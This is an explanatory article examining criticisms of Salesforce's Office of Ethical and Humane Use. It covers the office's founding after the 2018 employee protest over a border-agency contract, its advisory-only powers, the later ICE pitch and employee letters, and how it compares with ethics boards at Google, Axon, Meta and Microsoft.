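# Criticisms of Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use

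## What is the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, and why was it created?

The Office of Ethical and Humane Use ("the Office") is the unit of the American software company Salesforce that advises on how the company designs its products and what customers may do with them. Marc Benioff, the company's co-founder and chief executive, announced it in July 2018, a few weeks after hundreds of employees objected to a contract with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The Ethical Use Advisory Council ("the Council"), a group of employees, executives and outside experts, advises the Office.

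Salesforce sells software for tracking and serving customers, the workplace messaging service Slack, and Agentforce, a product for building AI agents that carry out tasks (Salesforce, 2026). Almost any organisation can use these tools, from a shoe retailer to a border agency, so people who object to what a Salesforce customer does can ask why the company sells to that customer.

Critics accuse Salesforce of ethics-washing, or advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Their oldest complaint is that the company founded the Office but kept its contract with CBP. As early as September 2018, CIO's *Marc Benioff calls for "ethical and humane use of technology"* (2018) remarked that some might take offence at his speaking of humane technology while the company refused to cut its ties with CBP. A second complaint is that the Office can advise against a sale but cannot veto it. The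 newest complaint comes from employees. TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* reports that some 1,400 of them signed a letter in 2026 warning that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use Agentforce to automate work such as handling tip-line reports, and that this could violate Salesforce's own policies on ethical use.

### The June 2018 letter

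The employees sent their letter to Benioff on Monday 25 June 2018. It had circulated since the previous week and carried more than 650 signatures. Bloomberg's *Salesforce Staff Ask CEO to Revisit Ties With Border Agency* attributed that count to a person familiar with the company. The letter responded to the Trump administration's "zero tolerance" policy on illegal immigration, under which the authorities had separated thousands of children from their parents at the Mexican border. President Trump had signed an order ending the separations a few days earlier, but *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (Meyer, 2018) reported that poor record-keeping might slow the children's return. The signatories wrote that the order only restored the earlier practice of detaining children together with their parents, which they also opposed.

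Gizmodo's *Salesforce Workers Urge CEO to 'Re-Examine' Work With Customs and Border Protection* printed the full text of the workers' letter, which names the Salesforce products Einstein Analytics, Analytics Cloud, Community Cloud and Service Cloud. Bloomberg reported that CBP used the analytics tools to help it recruit, and Community Cloud, software for building online groups, to let staff look up benefits and payroll. So a good part of the contract was personnel software of a kind any large employer might buy. The workers were most worried about Service Cloud, which organisations use to manage customer support and field staff, because Salesforce had announced in March that CBP would use it to "drive efficiencies around how U.S. border activities are managed".

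The employees asked Benioff to re-examine the contract and speak out against CBP's practices, but they did not explicitly ask him to cancel the contract. They also wanted a plan for examining how all the company's products were used and how much they contributed to harm.

*Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), the World Economic Forum's later case study of the Office, describes Emily Witt and the letter's other authors as designers and researchers who understood that a technology's design influences its use. It says they argued for changes to product design and development as well as for rules on use. The letter as Gizmodo printed it has no passage on design. Its closest demand is for a plan covering all products, and the study may be interpreting that demand in light of the authors' wider aims.

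The study is the fullest account of the Office's origins, and much of what follows relies on it. Two of its four lead authors worked for Salesforce, in the team that the study describes, and one of them also appears in it praising the Office's early days. Salesforce also funded two full-time employees, on loan to the Forum, to lead the project that published the study. The study is useful for dates, job titles and procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that the procedures worked.

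### Benioff's case for a central office

In a narrow first reply to the letter, a Salesforce spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was not working with CBP on the separation of families and knew of no Salesforce service that the agency used for that purpose. Fortune (2018) reported that, in a memo to staff two days after the letter, Benioff called the separations immoral and said he had urged the White House to end them, but he declined to reconsider the contract.

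Benioff offered a central office that would look for problems before they became protests, give employees a lasting say in the company's decisions and handle ethical concerns about design and use across the whole company. He preferred this to answering ethical objections one at a time as each hit a different part of the business, which he called "ethics whack-a-mole". According to the World Economic Forum study, the accompanying rule was that the company should settle such questions through product policy rather than customer by customer.

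The study leaves most of the argument for written rules unstated, but it is a decent one. A company that decides case by case will tend to act on whichever customer is in the news, and its decisions will depend on who complains loudest. A written rule applies to every customer, and customers can read it before signing. But a rule about products is poorly suited to a complaint about one buyer, and the employees objected to CBP having Service Cloud, not to the product itself. The Office responded fairly directly to their request for a plan covering all products, and Benioff's memo partly met their request to speak out, but the Office gave them nothing on the CBP contract.

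Benioff made the case publicly that September at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. He said that every technology company would have to ask whether what it was doing was ethical and humane, and that Salesforce would ask outside advisers as well as its own employees. CIO reported that immigration activists had put up a cage outside the hall with a sign reading "detention centre powered by Salesforce".

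### From the Office of Equality to the product organisation

Benioff placed the new unit inside the Office of Equality, which Chief Equality Officer Tony Prophet ran. The employees had arranged to meet Prophet on the day they sent the letter, and he led the ethics work while the company looked for a permanent head. In 2020, Salesforce described the unit's mandate as making sure its technology helped society, did not harm it, and upheld everyone's basic human rights.

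A few members of the Office of Equality and a team of outside consultants then drew up a shortlist of principles from international agreements, including the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The company sent a survey asking all of its roughly 30,000 employees to rank them. The Forum study's timeline dates the principles to August 2018 and the survey to October, so the August version was presumably the shortlist. *Pioneering technology, responsibly*, an account by Principia Advisory, the consultancy that helped with the drafting, adds that the team tested the principles on some of Salesforce's live business decisions. It does not name the decisions, so it is unclear whether the CBP contract was among them.

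Also in October, Salesforce commissioned a survey of 2,400 American consumers. About 69% wanted the companies they bought from to advocate for human rights, and the Forum study says that the results gave the initiative a "clear business case". Salesforce was open about expecting an ethical reputation to be profitable.

On 10 December 2018 Salesforce (2018) announced that Paula Goldman would become its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer. She had led a unit on technology and society at Omidyar Network, the social investment firm of eBay's founder, and had already sat on the Council. She started on 7 January 2019 with the rank of vice president and reported to Prophet.

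The study gives no date for the Office's later move, but its charts show the Office under Equality in 2018 and within the Tech, Marketing and Product organisation by 2021. During that period it also absorbed the company's accessibility team and the ethical AI practice that Kathy Baxter, a Salesforce researcher, had been building since 2016. The company's reason for the move was that the Office could shape products more directly from there. That seems right, since the staff now worked alongside the people who build the software, but the move also put them inside the organisation whose work they were supposed to question.

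### The five principles

In the 2022 study the principles read as follows:

- **Human rights:** Salesforce works to ensure that the direct use of its technology upholds equal and inalienable protections.
- **Privacy:** it designs products so that customers can protect individuals' data.
- **Safety:** it aims to protect people from direct harm by its technology.
- **Honesty:** it opposes the use of its technology to knowingly spread disinformation or conspiracy theories.
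- **Inclusion:** it seeks to create opportunity through equal access to technology.

The word "direct" limits the first and third principles, so the outcome of many cases depends on who decides what counts as direct. Salesforce's defence in June 2018 was that CBP did not use its software to separate families, and a principle limited to direct use and direct harm leaves room for that defence.

The fourth principle has also changed from honesty to transparency. According to a Salesforce training page, *Meet the Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology*, the company's AI models should respect the origin of data, and the company must disclose when an AI has created content that goes out automatically. Transparency defined this way is mostly a standard for the software, whereas honesty limited what customers might do with it.

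### Use policy and product design

The Office has two main jobs. (The training page adds a third, discussion with outside organisations.) The first is to propose rules on what customers may do. The World Economic Forum study describes the procedure. An employee raises a concern by email, on Slack or through a confidential portal, or the Office's own researchers spot one. The staff sort concerns by urgency and by the likely scale of harm, and check whether an existing policy already covers the case. If none does, they investigate with a set of five questions:

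- How directly does the use of Salesforce's technology link to the harm?
- How badly does the use conflict with the company's values or principles?
- How much would action by Salesforce do to reduce the harm?
- What legal and political issues arise around the world?
- What are other leading technology companies doing?

The company can use the third and fifth questions to justify continuing to serve a customer even when the harm is real, either because withdrawing would change little or because competitors have not withdrawn.

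The staff then take a recommendation to a subcommittee of the Council, usually several times, and from there to the company's executives, who decide. If they approve, the rule goes into the acceptable use policy, the contract terms that limit how customers use Salesforce's products. Salesforce credits this process with two rules in particular. Customers may not use its e-commerce platform to sell assault weapons to private individuals, and they may not use its bots in a way that misleads people into thinking they are dealing with a human. Other rules on the training page include a ban on facial recognition with Einstein Vision, the company's image-analysis software. All of these rules prohibit particular uses rather than particular customers or kinds of customer.

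The Office's second job, which the company calls Ethics by Design, is to work with the teams that build the products. In workshops, its staff ask engineers and designers to list a feature's intended and unintended consequences before launch. One result is that Einstein, the company's AI platform, warns users when a field in their data may bias a prediction, such as a ZIP code that correlates strongly with race. The Office also runs a session in the induction course for new technology, marketing and product staff, which by 2022 had reached 4,900 employees in two years. In an interview with Salesforce (2023), Goldman called Ethics by Design "a huge focus" of the Office and spoke more briefly about the policy team, which looks at how customers use the products. A protest like the one in 2018 falls almost entirely to the policy team, because the employees did not want CBP as a customer and better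 warnings about biased data would not have addressed that objection.

### The Office in 2026

The Office still exists, and Goldman still leads it. Salesforce's biography *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, updated in February 2026, also lists her as an executive vice president of Product, a higher rank than she held when she joined. The website for *Manage the Machine*, her September 2026 guide to using AI at work, lists the same two roles.

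Salesforce's description of the Office has shifted towards AI. In late 2024, its web page *Ethical & Humane Use of Technology* listed "Ethical Use Policy" as one of three focus areas, beside responsible AI and accessibility. The current page says the Office guides how the company "designs, develops, and deploys emerging technologies responsibly", and sets out principles for AI agents: accurate results, testing for harmful outputs, openness about when AI is involved, human oversight, and efficient use of energy and computing. These principles concern how the agents behave, regardless of the customer. The acceptable use policy and the Council now appear further down, in a list of governance structures and policies. The only board committee listed there covers cybersecurity and privacy. In 2022, according to the Forum study, the Office met every quarter with a board committee called Privacy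 and Ethical Use.

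## What happened to the government work that employees objected to?

Salesforce kept the CBP contract, and the agency was still building applications on the company's software in late 2025. By then Salesforce had also pitched its AI to ICE. It is unclear whether the pitch led to a contract, although some critics write as if it did.

### Benioff's memo and the "not involved" defence

In his memo of 27 June 2018, Benioff turned down the employees' request, saying that Salesforce's software was not involved in the family separations, which he condemned. The same day, the company pledged $1 million to organisations helping the families, and its chief operating officer, Keith Block, promised that its philanthropic arm would match employees' donations. In July, Benioff wrote on Twitter that CBP "follows our TOS" (terms of service) and that Salesforce had no agreement with ICE, according to ITPro's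 *Salesforce in fresh row over US immigration policy*.

Outsiders had little except the company's own publicity to check Benioff's account against. Salesforce's (2018) announcement of the contract that March was mostly about hiring and staff services, which fits his account, but it did not explain what the company meant by managing "border activities".

The denial may also have been narrower than it sounded. In *How Marc Benioff and Salesforce profit from ICE camps*, an article for a chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, Ferrari (2019) quotes the memo as saying that the products were "not directly involved", which does not rule out a substantial indirect contribution.

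### The customers' letter and the refused donation

On 17 July 2018, more than 20 organisations that used Salesforce, including Greenpeace, Free Press and Jobs with Justice, published an open letter asking Benioff to drop the contract. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that helped coordinate the letter, reported in its press release *“Drop the contract!” Salesforce customers call on CEO Marc Benioff* (2018) that related petitions to Salesforce, Microsoft and other technology companies had more than 100,000 signatures.

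The Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services (RAICES), a Texas nonprofit that gives migrants free and low-cost legal help, refused the $250,000 that Salesforce offered it from the $1 million. RAICES said it would accept only if Salesforce ended the CBP contract, which Salesforce would not do. RAICES's director, Jonathan Ryan, wrote that the group would not help the company "buy your way out of ethical responsibility" (Bach, 2018, *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000 Donation*). According to Ferrari, Benioff arranged a phone call with Ryan but cancelled it by email on the morning of the call because he was scuba diving.

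Benioff announced the Office in the same month. The customers and RAICES had asked Salesforce to end a contract, so an ethics office did little to satisfy them. In August, he and other executives said in an open letter that the Trump administration's immigration policies were hurting the economy. A campaigner quoted in Fight for the Future's *Salesforce CEO signs letter against immigration policies* (2018) called his signature "the ultimate hypocrisy", and the group urged speakers to pull out of Dreamforce.

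### Does recruiting software sustain an agency's work?

The critics of 2018 mostly did not dispute what Benioff said about the separations, but they thought it was irrelevant. Ferrari argued that CBP was paying Salesforce for help with hiring agents and managing the border, and that there was "no way to untangle this work" from the detention of migrants. Ryan made the same point seven years later in an essay, *The Cloud Beneath the Camps*. He accepted that the contract did not directly involve separating children, but only in the sense that a gun manufacturer never pulls the trigger.

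The best evidence for this view is in Salesforce's own announcement, where Linda Jacksta, a CBP official responsible for personnel, says that in a competitive hiring market law enforcement agencies have to adopt new technologies "as a tool for accomplishing their mission". So CBP did not regard its recruiting software as separate from its mission. An agency short of staff can do more once it fills its posts, whatever the software's direct use.

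But the argument applies equally to the firm that sells CBP its vehicles or runs its payroll, and neither Ferrari nor Ryan says where responsibility stops. It would be more defensible if responsibility depended on how much a product adds to what the agency can do and how easily the agency could buy the same thing elsewhere. By that standard, recruiting software probably falls somewhere in the middle, because it matters more than office supplies but Salesforce has competitors.

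The customers' letter avoids this difficulty because its argument does not depend on what the software does. It said that if every company with a contract cut its ties at once, the political pressure on the government would be enormous, and the press release cited the consulting firm McKinsey as one that had already left. This argument is weaker for a single company, which would give up the revenue and might change nothing at the border. But some company has to leave early for the others to follow, and an executive who had called the policy immoral was an obvious person to ask.

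### The CBP work after 2018

Federal procurement records show that CBP kept using Salesforce for years. HigherGov, a website that compiles these records, lists orders from April 2023 and August 2024, and a forecast of further work, *Enterprise Cloud Customer Relationship Management Platform (ECCRMP)*, which CBP published in November 2025.

| Date | Work | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Support for CBP's Salesforce "Center of Innovation" | $5.3 million | Ended March 2024 |
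| August 2024 | Salesforce support services | Up to $6.5 million | Could run until September 2026 |
| November 2025 | Salesforce technical services until March 2029 | $10 million to $20 million | Forecast, not a contract |

The 2023 order was initially worth $2.7 million, and its value nearly doubled when CBP extended it. It appears to have continued an earlier order, so the support work probably started earlier.

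CBP placed both orders with Steampunk, a contractor, not with Salesforce. The orders are good evidence that the agency kept using the platform, but they do not show what it paid Salesforce for licences. Salesforce's announcement of the original contract gave no price, Fight for the Future called the contract "multimillion dollar" without citing a figure, and Ferrari wrote in 2019 that the exact price was unclear. These sources therefore do not show how much money Salesforce would have lost by leaving in 2018, or how often CBP has renewed its licences since.

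The forecast describes Salesforce as "an instrumental platform" that lets CBP's technology office quickly build applications to support the agency's mission, and it mentions a growing backlog of requests for more. This goes well beyond the 2018 package, which was largely for recruiting and staff services. But CBP also handles trade and ordinary travel, and the forecast does not list the applications, so it is unclear how many serve enforcement. CBP expected to award the work to a small business in February 2026, so the forecast sum would not go directly to Salesforce.

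CBP placed these orders after Salesforce had set up the Office. The agency has continued to use the platform, whatever the Office has advised about CBP.

### The 2025 pitch to ICE

On 16 October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal Salesforce documents about ICE. According to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*, they included:

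- a five-page memo of 26 August, which presented Salesforce as well suited to help ICE hire 10,000 officers and agents "expeditiously" and so nearly triple its workforce;
- a spreadsheet of ICE "opportunities", the company's word for possible contracts;
- an internal presentation on how AI could help the agency analyse reports to its tip line and strengthen investigations.

This evidence shows that Salesforce tried to make a sale, but doesn't establish that it made one. Ryan wrote in an essay that week that Salesforce had "renewed and expanded" a contract with ICE, but the Washington Examiner describes only a pitch.

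Salesforce did not dispute that the documents were authentic but said it could not comment on them, according to KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE*. The company did say it had worked with the Obama and Biden administrations and that other technology firms were helping ICE, the Washington Examiner reported. Microsoft, IBM and Palantir had contracts with the agency. Pointing to other firms is a weak defence because their contracts do not make the work right, although they do suggest that ICE would have had other suppliers without Salesforce.

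KTVU also reported that Salesforce had worked with ICE itself under past administrations. This does not necessarily contradict Benioff's July 2018 tweet, which was about agreements in force at the time, but it does mean that "no agreement with ICE" was never a lasting commitment.

Benioff's 2018 defense of the CBP contract is harder to apply to the ICE pitch. In 2018 he could treat recruiting as separate from what agents went on to do, but the August memo offered recruiting software so that ICE could expand while the administration was pursuing mass deportations. The tip-line proposal is even closer to enforcement, because a tip can determine whom agents investigate. If ICE had bought that tool, Salesforce could hardly have said that its software was not involved in enforcement.

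The venture capitalist Ron Conway resigned from the board of the Salesforce Foundation, the company's philanthropic arm, on the day the *Times* story appeared. He had been a board member for ten years and a friend of Benioff's for more than 25. Fortune (2025) reported that Benioff had said the week before that he fully supported President Trump and wanted the National Guard in San Francisco. In his resignation email, Conway objected to those comments and to what he called Benioff's "willful ignorance" of the effects of ICE raids on families, not to the pitch. The passages that Fortune quoted do not mention Salesforce's software. Benioff withdrew his call for the National Guard after the backlash.

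### The February 2026 letter

Employee petitions against work with ICE had circulated since October, and a larger one followed after Benioff joked about the agency at the company's annual kickoff in Las Vegas in February 2026. He asked employees who had travelled from abroad to stand, then said ICE agents were in the building to keep tabs on them. Gazetteer SF's *Marc Benioff makes ‘cruel’ ICE jokes at Salesforce event* broke the story and reported that he made a second ICE joke later in the speech. On the company's Slack, one employee called the jokes unacceptable and questioned whether the company still had values, and the message drew almost 800 supportive emoji reactions. Some colleagues wrote about relatives who felt unsafe. In messages obtained by 404 Media for *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*, one employee complained that the company had made "ZERO mention"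 of their objections.

More than 1,400 employees signed the letter that followed, over twice as many as in 2018. The passage quoted in HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* says that the signatories were "deeply troubled" by reports of Salesforce's pitches to ICE, but does not claim that ICE had bought anything. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) likewise reports a demand to cancel all potential business with the agency.

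In 2018 employees asked Benioff to re-examine a contract. The 2026 signatories went further, asking him to denounce ICE's recent actions, bar immigration agents from using Salesforce software and support legislation to reform the agency, according to *Marc Benioff’s ICE ‘Joke’ Sparks Huge Community Backlash* (Martin, 2026). Their letter cited the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis.

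The letter's warning about Agentforce and the tip line also relied on the company's own ethical-use policies. Employees could not make this argument in 2018 because the Office and its policies did not yet exist. The Office has therefore helped critics inside the company by giving them a written standard to which they can hold Salesforce. But the demand to bar immigration agents altogether fits badly with the Office's rules, which cover uses rather than customers. A rule against using AI agents to sort tips for law enforcement would fit better, though ICE could still buy the recruiting software.

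Salesforce did not answer HR Brew's request for comment. Semafor noted that Capgemini, a French technology firm under similar pressure, had instead announced that it would sell the American subsidiary that held its ICE contract.

### The Army contracts

While its ICE business was still only a pitch, Salesforce signed much larger deals with the US Army. On 31 July 2025 the Army awarded a licence agreement to Computable Insights, a wholly owned Salesforce subsidiary, to combine all the Army's orders for Salesforce licences and support. In its announcement, *PEO Enterprise awards Army-wide ELA for CRM software* (Christ, 2025), the Army gave efficiency as the aim. Martin reported that by early 2026 Salesforce had also won a ten-year, $5.6 billion Army contract to supply products from Missionforce, its national security business.

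The CBP support orders are tiny compared with these sums. The US government is Salesforce's biggest customer, according to the Washington Examiner. Publicly refusing to serve ICE would now risk more than that agency's revenue, because it might anger an administration that buys far more through other departments. Any influence this risk had on Salesforce is a guess, and Benioff's praise for Trump suggests that he may not have wanted to refuse anyway.

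### The protests of August and September 2026

The next appeals came from outside the company. On 25 August 2026, followers of the Buddhist monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, whose teaching strongly influenced Benioff, gathered outside Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. Their open letter, signed by more than 630 individuals and congregations, asked Salesforce to end its contracts with ICE and sign a pledge supporting free elections. *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (Madrid-Lilly, 2026) describes the letter as written in the style of a "love letter" rather than a condemnation.

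Three weeks later, on 15 September, about 100 people protested outside Dreamforce. The organisers included a union of security workers and the activist network Bay Resistance, and the causes included ICE, the election pledge and support for security guards who were about to strike. One protester found that conference-goers took more flyers when she told them, "We're asking Salesforce to stand up for its own values." Both groups referred to ICE contracts as fact, but Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Salesforce had cancelled any potential business with the agency after the employees' letter.

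It is also unclear what part the Office played. The Washington Examiner, KTVU and HR Brew do not report that it reviewed the pitch or answered the employees. Under the procedure in the World Economic Forum study, one employee's concern is enough to start an assessment, and more than 1,400 had raised one. If the Office did assess the pitch, the company did not use its findings in the replies that the Washington Examiner and KTVU reported.

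## Can the Office or its Council stop a sale, and do other firms' boards have more power?

Neither the Office nor the Council can stop a sale. They advise Salesforce's top executives, who decide. Google, Axon and Microsoft have also kept the final decision for themselves. Meta has given an outside board binding power, but only over particular decisions about what stays on its platforms, not over its contracts.

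### From a concern to a decision

Someone outside Salesforce could have objected through the Office to the 2025 proposal to use AI on reports to ICE's tip line. According to Salesforce's *Human Rights Policy*, customers, suppliers and other outsiders can also use EthicsPoint, the company's confidential reporting system, and can do so anonymously where the law allows.

The Office's policy team would first ask how much harm could occur, how soon, to whom, and what could be done about it. No existing rule mentions tip lines, so the team would probably investigate. The World Economic Forum study lists focus groups, in-depth interviews and meetings with advocacy groups among the team's methods. The team would then take a recommendation to a subcommittee of the Council, whose members comment and ask for more research until they reach a consensus. Members who want a strict rule therefore have to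 persuade the others before the recommendation goes to the executives, and it may well be milder than some of them would like.

Executives make the final decision. In 2022 the co-chief executives made it, and one of them, Benioff, now holds the post alone. Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes much the same process in eight steps. One step, after the recommendation to leadership and before the rule takes effect, is to talk to customers and "prioritize their needs". That is reasonable, since a customer may need time to adapt, but it lets customers comment after the Council has given its advice.

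The World Economic Forum study mentions efforts to limit harm during an investigation, but it does not describe any power to delay a sale while the investigation continues. Under the published procedure, the sales team could close the tip-line deal before the subcommittee finished discussing it.

The Office has more control over products. According to Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*, in the year to January 2026 the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 AI features for customers before release. Riskier ones get a closer review and sometimes testing by the Office. Product teams are supposed to make the recommended changes and sign a statement before launch. This is the closest the Office comes to a veto, though the report does not give the number of launches delayed or cancelled as a result. The reviews also concern what a feature does, so Salesforce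 could still sell ICE a feature that had passed.

### The Council and the board committee

Salesforce picks the Council's internal members from a range of departments and countries, and invites outsiders for their expertise, including human rights advocates, AI ethics researchers, and people from universities and charities. It pays the outsiders, and employees below vice president, for serving. According to the World Economic Forum study, the pay should not affect members' ability to hold the company accountable. Paying members is defensible because unpaid seats would suit only people who could spare the time, but the company still chooses who advises it.

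The full Council meets four times a year, and smaller groups meet more often on urgent subjects. A separate AI Trust Council of executives meets every two weeks. Salesforce formed it to "align and speed up decision-making" on AI products.

The company's 2026 governance chart puts the Council in the lowest of three tiers, among the committees, below the board of directors and eight key executives. Those eight include the chief revenue officer but not Goldman, who runs the Office. The chart is only rough evidence of influence, but it suggests that the chief revenue officer would carry more weight than Goldman in an argument over a large contract.

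By 2025, Goldman was meeting every quarter with the board's Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee. This access could matter because directors can overrule a chief executive. But Salesforce says the meetings are for updates and feedback on AI priorities and does not mention approving contracts. Benioff also chairs the board.

### How a border recruiting contract would fare

The framework is hard to use against a contract like CBP's because Salesforce writes rules for products and applies them to every customer, and because it considers how directly its software is linked to a harm.

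Under the product-level approach, employees who objected to CBP's recruiting software would have had to turn their objection into a rule that any customer could break. A ban on recruiting software for law enforcement would apply to every police department in the country, which the employees weren't asking for. A ban on serving agencies that separate families would fit their complaint, but it depends on the customer's conduct elsewhere rather than its use of the product. The Office would probably have ended up with no rule, and the contract would have continued.

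The question about directness leads to the same result. Salesforce's software helps CBP find applicants. CBP hires some of them, supervisors give them assignments, and some then detain families under a policy made in Washington. Salesforce's part comes at the start, so the company can call the link indirect.

However, the number of steps between the software and a raid doesn't measure how much the software contributes. Salesforce's 2025 pitch to ICE was also for recruiting, so its link to any raid would have been about as indirect as in 2018. But Salesforce was offering to help the agency nearly triple its workforce, and if those posts would have stayed empty without the software, its effect would have been very large.

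Neither feature settles a case alone. Directness is one of five questions, and the World Economic Forum study gives no weights for them. Executives who wanted to refuse CBP could therefore have found grounds in the framework, though it did not push them to refuse.

### The firearms ban

Salesforce has been willing to turn away business over what a customer sells. In May 2019 the Sun Journal reported that the company had changed its acceptable use policy to bar retailers from using its e-commerce software to sell many kinds of guns. The ban covered automatic and various semi-automatic firearms, as well as parts such as magazines holding more than ten rounds. It applied to all new customers and to "a small number" of existing ones when their contracts expired.

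Salesforce would not name those customers, but the newspaper pointed to Camping World, a retailer whose outdoor-goods business sold such weapons. One analyst estimated that Camping World spent more than $1 million a year on Salesforce's e-commerce software and that switching could cost double that. So Salesforce was prepared to lose some revenue and impose costs on customers whose business was legal.

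It is less certain that the Office was responsible. Goldman had been in her job for about four months, and the Sun Journal could not establish whether she had helped develop the rule. In a 2020 article, Salesforce credited the ban to the Office's framework. But in 2018 Benioff had already pledged $1 million to March for Our Lives, a gun-control group, and the e-commerce company Shopify had adopted a similar ban. Salesforce told Gizmodo that it had reviewed similar policies. Benioff probably welcomed the rule, and another firm had already tried one like it, so the ban is little evidence of whether the Office can overcome opposition within Salesforce.

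The ban also drew the opposite complaint, that a software supplier should not police lawful trade. Mark Oliva of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, a firearms trade group, called it "corporate-policy virtue signaling" and said it discriminated against gun owners. At a shareholder meeting described in the National Legal and Policy Center's *Salesforce CEO Confronted for Using Company for His Personal Activism*, Paul Chesser presented the ban as Benioff's personal politics. He said the board was "a facade" and asked for a chair independent of the chief executive. Chesser has little in common politically with the people who protest outside Dreamforce, but they could use his argument that Benioff's power is unchecked.

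I think this complaint has some force when a customer has built its whole business on one supplier's software, because leaving is then slow and expensive. Salesforce partly addressed it by putting the rule in writing and waiting for contracts to expire. The complaint would also apply to a ban on sales to ICE, since the agency acts under federal law, although a government can find another supplier more easily than a shop can.

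The gun rule is also hard to reconcile with the question about directness. Most of the harm from a rifle comes after the sale, when somebody fires it, just as the harm from a border policy comes after the hiring. Salesforce could answer that its platform would process the gun sale itself, which it wanted to stop, whereas there is nothing wrong with hiring someone. This distinction is fair, but it works only if the sale counts as the harm.

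### What the current policies say about policing and immigration

The acceptable use policy that Salesforce (2025) updated on 8 July 2025 does not mention immigration or borders. It still has the firearms rule, which covers advertising as well as sales worldwide, but only where the buyers are private citizens. Another rule, much closer to the dispute over ICE, bars customers from using the company's services to run a privately owned, for-profit prison or detention centre in the United States if they are its main operator.

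The definition includes places that hold people pending an "administrative proceeding", which would cover privately run immigration detention. It does not include facilities that the government runs itself. A private company therefore may not use Salesforce's software to operate a detention centre, but the agency that sends people there may use it to hire its officers. The rule also weakens the argument that a policy about uses cannot restrict a kind of customer, because in practice it rules out most of what a prison company would want the software for.

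Salesforce introduced a separate policy for AI in 2023, which CIO Dive reported would bar automating decisions with legal effects, among other uses. In the version dated 5 August 2025, Salesforce (2025) says more about policing:

- Customers may not predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely on profiling" or on personality traits.
- They may not use "real-time biometric recognition in public spaces for law enforcement purposes", unless the law expressly permits an exception.
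- They may not use AI in automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" unless a human makes the final decision and weighs other factors too. They must also be open about the AI's role, and the people affected must have a right to an explanation.

Several of these rules closely follow bans in the European Union's AI Act. Salesforce says it wrote the policy partly to fit regulations, industry standards and the terms of the companies that supply its AI models. The rules can still matter in the United States, where a federal agency is not subject to the European law but would be bound by its contract with Salesforce.

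The rule on automated decisions gives the employees who signed the 2026 letter a stronger case than they might seem to have. If ICE used Agentforce to sort tips, it could easily have an officer make the final decision, but it would also have to offer the people it investigated an explanation of the AI's role, which an enforcement agency seems very unlikely to do. However, the rule might not apply, because ICE could argue that sorting only sets the order in which officers read tips and is not part of a decision with legal effects. Someone at Salesforce would have to decide whether that is right, and the policy does not assign that decision to the Council.

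A customer that breaks either policy is in material breach of its contract, which can give Salesforce grounds to end the contract. In practice, the Office first tries to bring customers back into compliance, according to the World Economic Forum study.

### The case for advice over a veto

In the 2020 article, Goldman said talk of ethical technology often leads to the question "whose ethics?" Salesforce responded by consulting people who disagree. Rachel Gillum, who helped manage the Council, said its debates caught deficiencies and unintended consequences. The World Economic Forum study similarly argues that no one person or company could have all the answers.

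These are good reasons to ask for advice, but they don't explain why the advice shouldn't be binding. A better argument is that executives answer to shareholders, and sometimes to a court, when the company cancels a contract, while an outside adviser who attends four meetings a year does not. Advisers with a veto would also need to see confidential negotiations, and the company would be tempted to appoint people who were unlikely to use the veto.

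A middle course is possible, in which advisers publish their recommendations and executives have to give reasons for rejecting them. The procedure described in the World Economic Forum study has no such step, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Council objected to a contract and was overruled, or never discussed it.

### Google, Axon, Meta and Microsoft

| Body | Members and pay | Binding? | Publicity | What happened in a conflict |
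|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council, 2019 | Eight outside experts, unpaid | No | Google announced the members | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Outside experts on law, technology and policing | No | Published reports | Nine members resigned over Taser drones |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Outside experts, paid through a trust that Meta funds | On individual content decisions, but not on policy | Publishes its decisions | Meta removed a post but refused to suspend the account |
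| Microsoft's Aether committee and Office of Responsible AI | Employees | Senior leaders have the final say | Annual report on responsible AI since 2024 | Microsoft gave up some sales |

Google's council had the least chance to act because it never met. Google announced it in March 2019 to advise on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition, and planned four meetings a year. Google disbanded the council after more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google later changed the principles too, dropping its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms in February 2025.

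Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its board's advice in 2019 and agreed not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop the drones for schools anyway. Within days he had paused the project and nine board members had resigned. The vote had not stopped him, and he apparently paused the project because of the public outcry. It helped that the members could speak openly about how they had voted.

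Axon later set up a new advisory council, but its 2019 commitment on facial recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list. A company can abandon advice it once accepted, and Salesforce can likewise change its policy by posting a new version online.

Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. In 2023 the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but that recommendation wasn't binding, and Meta declined. The Board could therefore decide what happened to the video but not to the powerful user who had posted it. The question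 Salesforce's employees wanted answered about CBP was likewise about what to do with a powerful user.

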